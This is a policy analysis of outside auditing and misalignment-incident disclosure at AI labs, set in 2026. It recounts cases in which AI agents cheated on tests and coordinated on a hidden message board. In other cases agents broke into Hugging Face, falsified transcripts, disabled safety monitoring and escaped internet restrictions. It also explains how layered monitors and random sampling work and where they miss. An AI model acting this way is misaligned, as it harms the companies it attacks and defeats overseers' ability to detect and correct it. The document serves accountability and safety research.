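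Brundage and colleagues argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Companies already show secrets under controlled conditions to financial auditors, potential buyers, product laboratories and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems, so confidentiality alone can't justify refusing an audit.

Accounting is also a warning, because companies usually pay their own auditors. The United States created a board to oversee these auditors in 2002, after scandals such as the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved its accounts. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI and say someone should look for alternatives to having companies pay. Financial auditors also have detailed accounting rules to apply, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to score a test. And a model can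 change within days, so under the proposal an audit's conclusions would lapse once their assumptions no longer hold.

The paper's contributors include staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, three of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments. They know the practical obstacles well, but their organisations could also gain work and influence if audits became normal. According to the paper, listing a contributor doesn't imply that their employer endorses it.

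### Training a model not to act covertly

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study of a training method meant to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's models learned to read a set of principles against such behaviour and reason about them before acting. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations containing more than 180 scenarios that differed from the training material.

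The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model, a cut of about 97%, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. Unlike OpenAI's 65% cut in bad answers to sensitive conversations, these figures include the rates before and after. Like OpenAI's scores on hard prompts, though, they don't measure how often users encounter the behaviour.

A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, and they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. Awareness is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. If training had only taught o3 to spot tests, the model would still have acted covertly at least 13% of the time when it failed to spot one, so it would have had to recognise at least 97% of the tests to reach an overall rate of 0.4% (1 − 0.4 ÷ 13).

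A year later, Apollo had the same problem with Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs (17 of 10,000), compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol (36 of 100). But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way, given how often Astra showed awareness of being tested and how little time there was for testing.

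Astra's stated awareness of being tested can't easily explain so large a gap. If Astra also stated this awareness in 41.1% of the runs of this task, and without it would have falsified data as often in those runs as in the others, its overall rate would have been about 0.29% (0.17 ÷ 0.589), still far below 36%. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and no evaluator can correct for awareness that leaves no trace in the transcript.

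Apollo and OpenAI researchers worked on the 2025 study together. This let Apollo help study a training method, which a customer could not do, but OpenAI stood to benefit if the method worked and helped write up the result.

### Rivals as evaluators

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their findings in August. They tested models that were already on sale, using APIs, and relaxed some external safeguards for the tests.

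A rival's praise is somewhat credible because the rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to publish them. Anthropic judged that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in many of its tests. Anthropic was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more likely to cooperate with simulated misuse.

OpenAI's test of factual accuracy showed why it helps when two companies with different habits compare results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which kept their errors low. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more mistakes. Reporting only the error rate or only the refusal rate would have favoured one company over the other.

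Still, the two companies depended on each other's goodwill. Both knew they were about to publish results on each other's models, which could discourage harsh wording. They also share some assumptions about good behaviour, so both sets of tests could miss the same fault. Neither company gave the other its training records or data from real users for the tests.

### Three answers to one question about GPT-5.6 Sol

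METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

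| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Estimate beyond the suite's reliable range |

To take an invented example, suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly 40% of the time, cheats 35% of the time and fails the other 25%. METR fits a curve to success rates by task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. With only these two points, a standard curve crosses at about 10 hours if cheating counts as failure, 34 hours if cheating runs are excluded, and 256 hours if cheating counts as success. Small changes in the success rate on the longest tasks matter so much because the curve has to extend beyond them.

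Each rule also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure shows how much work the model does in the permitted way, but it can understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding loopholes. Leaving it out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so that estimate rules out very little.

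METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded, in agreement with OpenAI, that the model was not far ahead of others and did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

METR found the model's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. A company that catches cheating may also catch more dangerous behaviour. But METR acknowledged that clumsy misbehaviour is easier to catch than careful concealment. It wrote that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because training could have taught that model to avoid detection. It added that a test before release can't settle the matter without deep access to the company's internal systems.

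### AISI's test of Astra and OpenAI's account

AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, including the internet. Astra was supposed to attack only the targets in the exercise, but it completed an attack on outside software projects in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

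Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs. The two percentages would fit as few as 48 runs per model (14 of 48 for one and 3 of 48 for the other). Even with so few runs, a 95% interval for the difference would be about 8 to 37 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

OpenAI's system card, published 25 days before AISI's own post, gives a lower figure. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly. The drop suggests that clear instructions prevent most, but not all, of these attacks. The 12% and 29.2% figures may come from different sets of runs or different definitions of an attack, so one doesn't necessarily correct the other.

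Astra's behaviour was also more mixed than the headline rate suggests. It tried to ask for permission in 81% of cases, while the two older models never asked, according to Help Net Security. But an automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as approval even after noting that no person had written the reply.

OpenAI's summary at the start of the card presents Astra as "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a test similar to AISI's, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and placed an easier, off-limits target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. AISI ranked the two models in the opposite order on its test.

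Several explanations are possible. OpenAI built its test after the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents attacked another company during hard tasks of the same kind. It didn't train Astra on copies of the test, but it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned to leave nearby test equipment alone, but not software projects on the internet. Ability also matters, because completing an attack takes skill. If Sol had tried just as often and failed, AISI's completion rate would make Sol look better behaved than it was. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in the wider range of attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation.

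Astra may also have attacked because it recognised that the internet was simulated. It often considered this possibility in its reasoning and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can get hurt, the 29.2% figure is much weaker evidence of how it would act in the real world. But AISI pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly concluded this in earlier incidents, and real systems were affected.

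OpenAI bases its broader claim on a simulation of its employees' coding work. The company gave both models 54,218 past tasks, and an automated monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, or 53% less often for Astra (95% interval roughly 30% to 69%). This result is consistent with AISI's if Astra oversteps less in everyday programming but completes more attacks when a hard security task gives it a reason to. Whether Astra is "better aligned" would then depend on the kind of work, and an average over mostly ordinary coding tasks would barely reflect the problem AISI found.

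### What outsiders confirmed

Astra's system card is a useful test case because it covers many outside evaluations. The table lists OpenAI's main claims beside outside evidence, including a test that AISI published in December.

| OpenAI's claim about Astra | Evidence from outsiders | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 55.8% on virology troubleshooting | SecureBio measured 57.8%, leaving out refusals | Closely matched |
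| Is better than Sol at cyberattacks | Irregular: 86 of 226 challenges solved, against Sol's 34 | Confirmed |
| Reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity | AISI supports part of this; Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets | Partly supported |
| Resists hidden instructions better than Sol | Gray Swan, a security firm: 8.5% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, against 27.0% | Supported, in a test run with OpenAI |
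| Is better aligned than Sol | AISI found more unrequested attacks; Apollo found less falsification but gave it little weight | Disputed |
| Gives safer answers on mental health and to teenagers | None in the card | OpenAI's word alone |

The virology result comes closest to a replication. SecureBio and OpenAI apparently used the same question set but treated refusals differently. OpenAI's score is 55.8%, or 63.1% if refusals count as successes, which implies that the model refused about 7.3% of the questions. Excluding refusals, as SecureBio did, gives 60.2%. The remaining 2.4-point difference from SecureBio's score could easily be due to chance with 322 questions.

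Cybersecurity is harder to judge because OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts reported that Astra broke into a widely used browser and an operating system, but withheld the product names for security reasons. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a large improvement on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the most difficult ones.

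In December, AISI tested the models on a simulated company network built without a planted way in. Help Net Security reported in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429. This supports OpenAI's claim that the model can attack a hardened system without human guidance. But the network had no human defenders, one standard protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

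Outside evaluators mostly tested how Astra could harm people other than its user, which is the area where governments have built their expertise. The card lists no outside test of how well Astra answers someone in distress. OpenAI publishes its own scores for that, and newspapers print those scores more often than any others.

### Reasons for limiting access

Security is the companies' most convincing reason for limiting evaluators' access. An evaluator that receives a dangerous model without guardrails becomes another place from which it could escape or be stolen. AISI encountered this risk in its own laboratory, where it ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had left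 internet access enabled and hadn't told the agents exactly how they could use it.

Companies have lost control of agents in their own tests too, so the argument supports making test environments safer wherever the tests take place, rather than keeping tests in-house. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to give its testing partners recommended security controls, and AISI described changes to its own setup in October. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team work on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

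Trade secrets are a weaker reason for controlling what evaluators publish. A company can check that a report doesn't reveal confidential details, which METR considers reasonable, without having the right to block a conclusion about risk. An auditor could publish a redacted version and give the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. If the contract also required the auditor to mark each redaction, readers would at least know where something was missing.

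Companies also have little time before a launch. OpenAI's chief research officer has said the company is releasing models more often, so a month-long outside test could take up much of the time between releases. Evaluators could start earlier and continue after the launch, as AISI did with Astra. But a finding that arrives weeks after the launch can't protect the first customers, and AISI still ran out of time for some of its planned tests of how well people could monitor the model.

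### What has begun and what companies have promised

Embedded evaluators could ease the shortage of time, because they would work inside a company for longer than a few days before each release. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. METR had already examined records at OpenAI that summer for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

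OpenAI's pledge has led to the pilot it announced in November. Having evaluators inside the company doesn't by itself show how much they can see or publish. People who work beside a company's staff for months may understand its systems far better than a visitor would, but they may also become reluctant to embarrass colleagues or risk their access. The contract matters most when the evaluators and the company disagree. A published finding that OpenAI disputed would be better evidence of independence than a favourable report.

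On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that chose a lenient auditor or ignored a critical one would face at most political pressure.

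State legislation may prove firmer. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, which could help customers and officials identify them. A registry alone doesn't oblige a lab to hire an auditor or guarantee that the auditor is competent. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028. If OpenAI keeps releasing models at its 2026 pace, each audit will cover several models, and some will have been replaced before the auditor reports.

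## Incident reports: what was disclosed, when, and by whom first

A misalignment incident, in which a model acts against its developer's instructions or intentions, happens without warning, and often only the developer has the records. How soon a company notices an incident and tells the public is therefore evidence of its openness that a test scheduled with evaluators can't provide.

Two delays can keep an incident from the public: the detection lag, which lasts until the company notices the incident, and the disclosure lag, which lasts from then until the public learns of it. A long detection lag points to weak monitoring. If the disclosure lag is long, the company knew about the incident and stayed silent, sometimes for a good reason, such as giving a victim time to repair its systems.

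| Incident | Happened | Company knew | Outsiders learned | First to speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July (the breach), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Incident at Meta | Months earlier | – | 5 August | Meta |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with posts | Spring 2026 | Weeks before it became public | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
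| Incident at Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | – | 10 September (the government) | – |
| OpenAI agents intrude into RubyGems, a software repository | – | – | By 16 September | A third party |
| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI model reaches the internet during training | 20 September 2026 | Within 15 minutes | By 25 September | OpenAI |
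| OpenAI agents weaken safety monitoring | 3 and 6 October 2026 | – | By 21 October | OpenAI |

Google also confirmed an incident, but only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Anthropic came forward itself, and Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributed the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* counted Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that reported incidents months after the fact. That description doesn't distinguish a company that hid an incident from one that was slow to find it.

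In the Medicare case, the Australian government heard of the incident 84 days after it happened, but the date the developer found out is missing. If the developer had known since June, it left the government uninformed for 12 weeks. If it found out in September, it disclosed quickly but had a serious gap in its monitoring.

### Early warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity inside their own network, and the next day they found evidence that the attackers were OpenAI's agents. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July, one day after finding the evidence. It had taken about nine days to detect the incident.

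OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows that staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using shared software to exchange messages with other agents, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

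Another alert came on 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage in the shared software. Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, took the software offline and blocked the routes they knew about. They resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. The managers responsible for incidents didn't yet realize that agents were coordinating through an improvised message board.

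Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described a failure to act as well as a failure to notice. OpenAI's tools raised an alert 14 days before the attack began. The people who investigated it understood where the activity came from but not how dangerous it was, so an earlier or more prominent alert might have made no difference.

OpenAI deserves some credit for going public within a day, but Hugging Face was already close to discovering OpenAI's role. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen login credentials when OpenAI contacted it about them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, so OpenAI could hardly have expected its role to stay secret for long.

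### OpenAI's report and the outside investigation

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published their own analysis on the same day OpenAI published its report. Fortune (2026) compared the two.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Period | May to late July | Mainly 7 to 13 July |
| Subject | The course of the attack, OpenAI's response, its causes and remedies | What the agents did, wrote to one another and reasoned |
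| Main evidence | Company records and a review of millions of model runs | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts |

OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation. Three researchers spent six days on its premises instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

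OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

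Both reports trace the attack to tasks that agents couldn't solve. With no honest way to succeed, the agents looked for a way to cheat and found each other. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700 ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)).

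This agreement is weaker evidence than two separate confirmations would be, because OpenAI used the outsiders' findings in its own report. METR and Redwood hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

It was the outsiders who estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also described how one agent assigned work to others, and how some agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack went beyond their task.

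The accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI said the attack was an attempt to find solutions to the test. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's own investigation also found that the agents were looking for answers in its datasets, and one of its engineers thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR and Redwood concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had found a universal cheat within four hours but didn't use it because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got their answers.

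METR understood that OpenAI had never put such a check in place. If so, the agents attacked another company to get around a check that didn't exist, and they could have submitted their cheated answers for full marks. A published score from such a test could count cheating as skill unless someone reads the transcripts.

The outsiders' explanation is better supported than Hugging Face's, because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its systems. But three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR itself calls often unreliable.

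The two reports also seem to conflict on tampering. METR and Redwood found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if they concern different records. Anyone relying on those monitors to catch the next incident would want to know which records agents can alter.

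No outside report covers the most important part of the detection lag. METR's scope excluded the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation. METR had access to material from the days after 26 June but reviewed almost no transcripts from before 7 July. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was acting as an adviser to OpenAI. The public has only OpenAI's account of why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

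METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reported that investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI believes that training rewarded agents for improvised cooperation and so made the message board more likely. Of the proposed steps, only removing training data could test that explanation directly, but it would take far more resources than six days of reading.

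### An incident that OpenAI chose not to report

Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had written in the spring of 2026 on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode.

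Reuters had meanwhile reported that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki and decided to say nothing. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relayed that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. This was a disclosure lag in the strict sense, and it might have continued indefinitely if nobody had looked at an old website.

OpenAI's reasons were that the episode wasn't a security incident and that it resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times (*OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*).

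The first reason is partly reasonable, because writing on a site that accepts public edits may not involve breaking into anything. But it addresses only harm to the site's security. The public also has an interest in whether OpenAI could keep its agents in their test environment, even when an escape does no damage. If OpenAI waits for damage before it reports an escape, outsiders will hear about the problem only after somebody has been harmed.

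Applying OpenAI's second reason would hide recurrence. When a company reports the first case of a behaviour and then treats later ones as old news, readers can't tell whether its remedy worked, or whether the fault appeared once or appears every week.

OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing misalignment incidents as well as the general tendencies of its models, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

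### The framework of 16 September

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out the new rules. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate it and decide, without any outsiders taking part, whether to make it public. An employee who disagrees can take the case to senior leadership.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three disclosure tracks. OpenAI aims to take no more than six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure, and no more than 12 if the case needs a minor investigation. The third track is for larger investigations, usually complex cases that involve other organisations. It has no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes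 investigating, but legal or security obligations can delay the details.

OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the third track, so the company's most serious incident would have had no deadline, although OpenAI disclosed it faster than either target requires. The exception exists because publishing a security flaw before the affected company has fixed it could invite more attacks. OpenAI could still promise to announce within a set number of days that an incident had occurred and add the details later. It did much the same in July, when it published a first account and then added dated updates (OpenAI, 2026).

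Before September, OpenAI had no fixed procedure for such reports. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company calling its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited until it could report several cases together or include them in a new model's system card. When a case is held for the next system card, the product's marketing schedule determines when the public learns of it, and the public may never learn of it if OpenAI cancels the model, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

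Kai Chen, OpenAI's new head of alignment research, told Wired that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed", according to the Indian Express. His statement did not specify an acceptable speed or commit OpenAI to anything. Within days, however, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for its most advanced models after another escape.

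Chen told Axios that OpenAI had lacked adequate security controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected. Fried and Sabin added that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented a lot of these incidents. That view is largely consistent with OpenAI's, but if a basic control would have stopped the agents, the speed of progress explains less than Chen suggested.

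### Six cases, and how long they took to surface

OpenAI released six cases with the framework. They included models hiding mistakes from users, a model using an exposed access key without permission, and agents sharing files through public websites. The company had observed the cases in the previous six months, but the oldest happened in October 2025.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* and Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* give the dates needed to tell the two lags apart for four of the incidents.

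| Case | Happened | Discovered | Detection lag | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File uploaded so that a model could cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 206 to 236 days | 114 days |
| Exposed access key used | 15 May 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 10 days | 114 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol tells itself to hide mistakes | During training | 9 July 2026 | – | 69 days |
| Unreleased Astra-family model writes itself unrelated instructions | 18 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 | 22 days | 38 days |

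OpenAI took about seven months to notice the October upload, then waited almost four more before telling anyone. It found at least two of the cases on the same day in May, which suggests staff were searching old records rather than responding to alerts as they came in.

Even the shortest disclosure lag in the table, 38 days, is about 27 business days, more than twice OpenAI's longer target. OpenAI broke no promise, because the targets didn't exist then, but meeting them would require it to disclose incidents much faster than it did.

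At least one of the six probably wasn't new. It concerned agents that used shared software as a message board during training, and OpenAI's technical report had described that behaviour in August. The Indian Express, like Fried and Sabin, presented all six as new or previously unreported.

OpenAI warned that the cases are individual instances and don't show how often its models misbehave. It also said they aren't a complete list and don't cover the full range of severity. Because OpenAI chose which cases to disclose, six cases in six months don't give a rate of misbehavior.

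One of the reports did contain rates. According to Mediafax, OpenAI detected instructions to conceal mistakes or other misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra, a fall of about 87%. A model writes these summaries to itself so that it can continue a long task.

The count of detected instructions includes only those the monitor caught. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own evaluations had found that Astra's written reasoning reveals much less about potential misbehaviour than before. If Astra's summaries are also less revealing, some of the fall could come from concealment that the monitor missed. For concealment to explain the whole fall, the monitor would have had to miss seven of every eight cases it would have caught in Sol. That seems unlikely, but a smaller loss of detection could make the improvement look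 considerably better than it was.

### Whether OpenAI met its own deadlines

The framework's first test came four days later, on Sunday 20 September, when an OpenAI model in training got round the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI had published an account of the incident by Friday 25 September, at most five business days later and within the stricter target. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) relayed that account.

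On 3 and 6 October, agents working on internal coding tasks weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reported OpenAI's disclosure on 21 October, so OpenAI disclosed the incidents at most 13 and 11 business days after they happened. Even if staff noticed both incidents at once, OpenAI met the longer target or came close to it. Whether it would have met the six-day target depends on when it found the incidents and which track it chose.

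These October cases are also good evidence for the framework because OpenAI published them even though no victim, researcher or journalist was likely to expose them. Exposure was unlikely because neither case affected an outside website or service. OpenAI published them less than seven weeks after it had defended its silence about the wiki.

Another weakness of the deadlines is that they apply only to cases OpenAI decides to disclose, so it can withhold a case without missing a deadline. Outsiders would learn more from a regular count of how many cases employees had flagged, how many OpenAI had published and how long each track had taken. OpenAI could release those numbers without describing any security flaws. Outsiders could also use them to see whether staff tend to put awkward cases on the track that has no deadline.

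Chen told Axios that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI's targets apply only to OpenAI, so readers have no shared deadline for comparing it with Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. A company that publishes more cases may look worse, as OpenAI did when it released its estimates of users in distress.

### A replay of an attack that OpenAI already understood

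On 29 October, OpenAI claimed that its new monitoring would have caught the Hugging Face attack in time. The company replayed the recorded activity with the new system switched on. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

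Diario TI's *OpenAI* noted that the company had carried out this reconstruction itself and that nobody had published an independent validation. OpenAI also built the new system already knowing exactly what had happened. The reconstruction can therefore show that the system would have detected this incident, but it shows less about whether the system will detect a different one or how often it will raise false alarms.

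OpenAI's technical report dates the agents' first access to the public internet to 8 July and describes an agent breaking out of its isolated environment on the night of 9 July. An interval of a little over 30 hours before the attack of 11 July fits the second date better. If OpenAI measured the interval from the breakout, some agents had already been online for about a day by then.

The problems in July went beyond speed. OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running during those tests, so the new coverage closes a gap. But other tools had raised an alert on 27 June, and staff decided that the test could continue. A replay can measure when an alert would have arrived, but not how the person on call would have responded.

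The new system first screens all traffic with detectors that use little compute and check for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A second model then reads the recent reasoning and actions of any flagged agents, and further AI investigators examine the most worrying cases before the system alerts a person. Because the detectors might miss an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the unflagged traffic to the second model.

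That random sample is much more likely to catch a behaviour shown by many agents than one shown by a single agent. Suppose the first detectors miss a new behaviour entirely and each agent that shows it produces one piece of traffic. A lone agent that hid a mistake would usually be missed, because its traffic would have only a 5% chance of reaching the second stage. With 14 agents, the chance that at least one piece of traffic gets there rises to about 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴), and with 45 it is about 90%. An event with 700 participants would almost certainly reach the second stage, where the reviewing model would still have to recognise it.

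The September escape is stronger evidence than the replay because it was a real event. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. But it is only one case, and one that OpenAI caught. Outsiders could test the system properly by planting incidents that its designers hadn't seen, then publishing how many the system missed and how many false alarms it raised.

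OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Restricting internet access may be more effective than monitoring, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading an alert correctly.

### Which incidents governments must hear about

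Few of these incidents clearly fall under an American reporting duty. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The law covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
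- A catastrophic risk causes harm. Fortune (2026) gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, so it could plausibly count only as the fourth kind of incident. Supporting that classification, the agents tried to falsify their own transcripts, and ExploitGym tests hacking ability rather than deception. But a regulator would also have to find that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI could dispute. The wiki episode fits even less well. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the American transparency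 laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events, and he wants legislators to expand them.

New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident once it takes effect in January 2027, but the deadline will apply only to incidents the law covers.

OpenAI has signed the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Next Web reported that the code gives companies five days to report a serious security breach and 15 days to report serious harm, and that the wiki episode doesn't clearly fit either category. The Hugging Face attack looks much more like a serious security breach, since the agents reached private data and computers that belonged to another company.

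Incidents reported to a government may not become public. California keeps individual incident reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymised, combined information each year. A regulator could learn of an incident within 15 days while customers and researchers waited for a company's blog post. OpenAI says it is working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. Such a rule would help outsiders most if it required every public report to state when the incident happened and when the company first knew about it.
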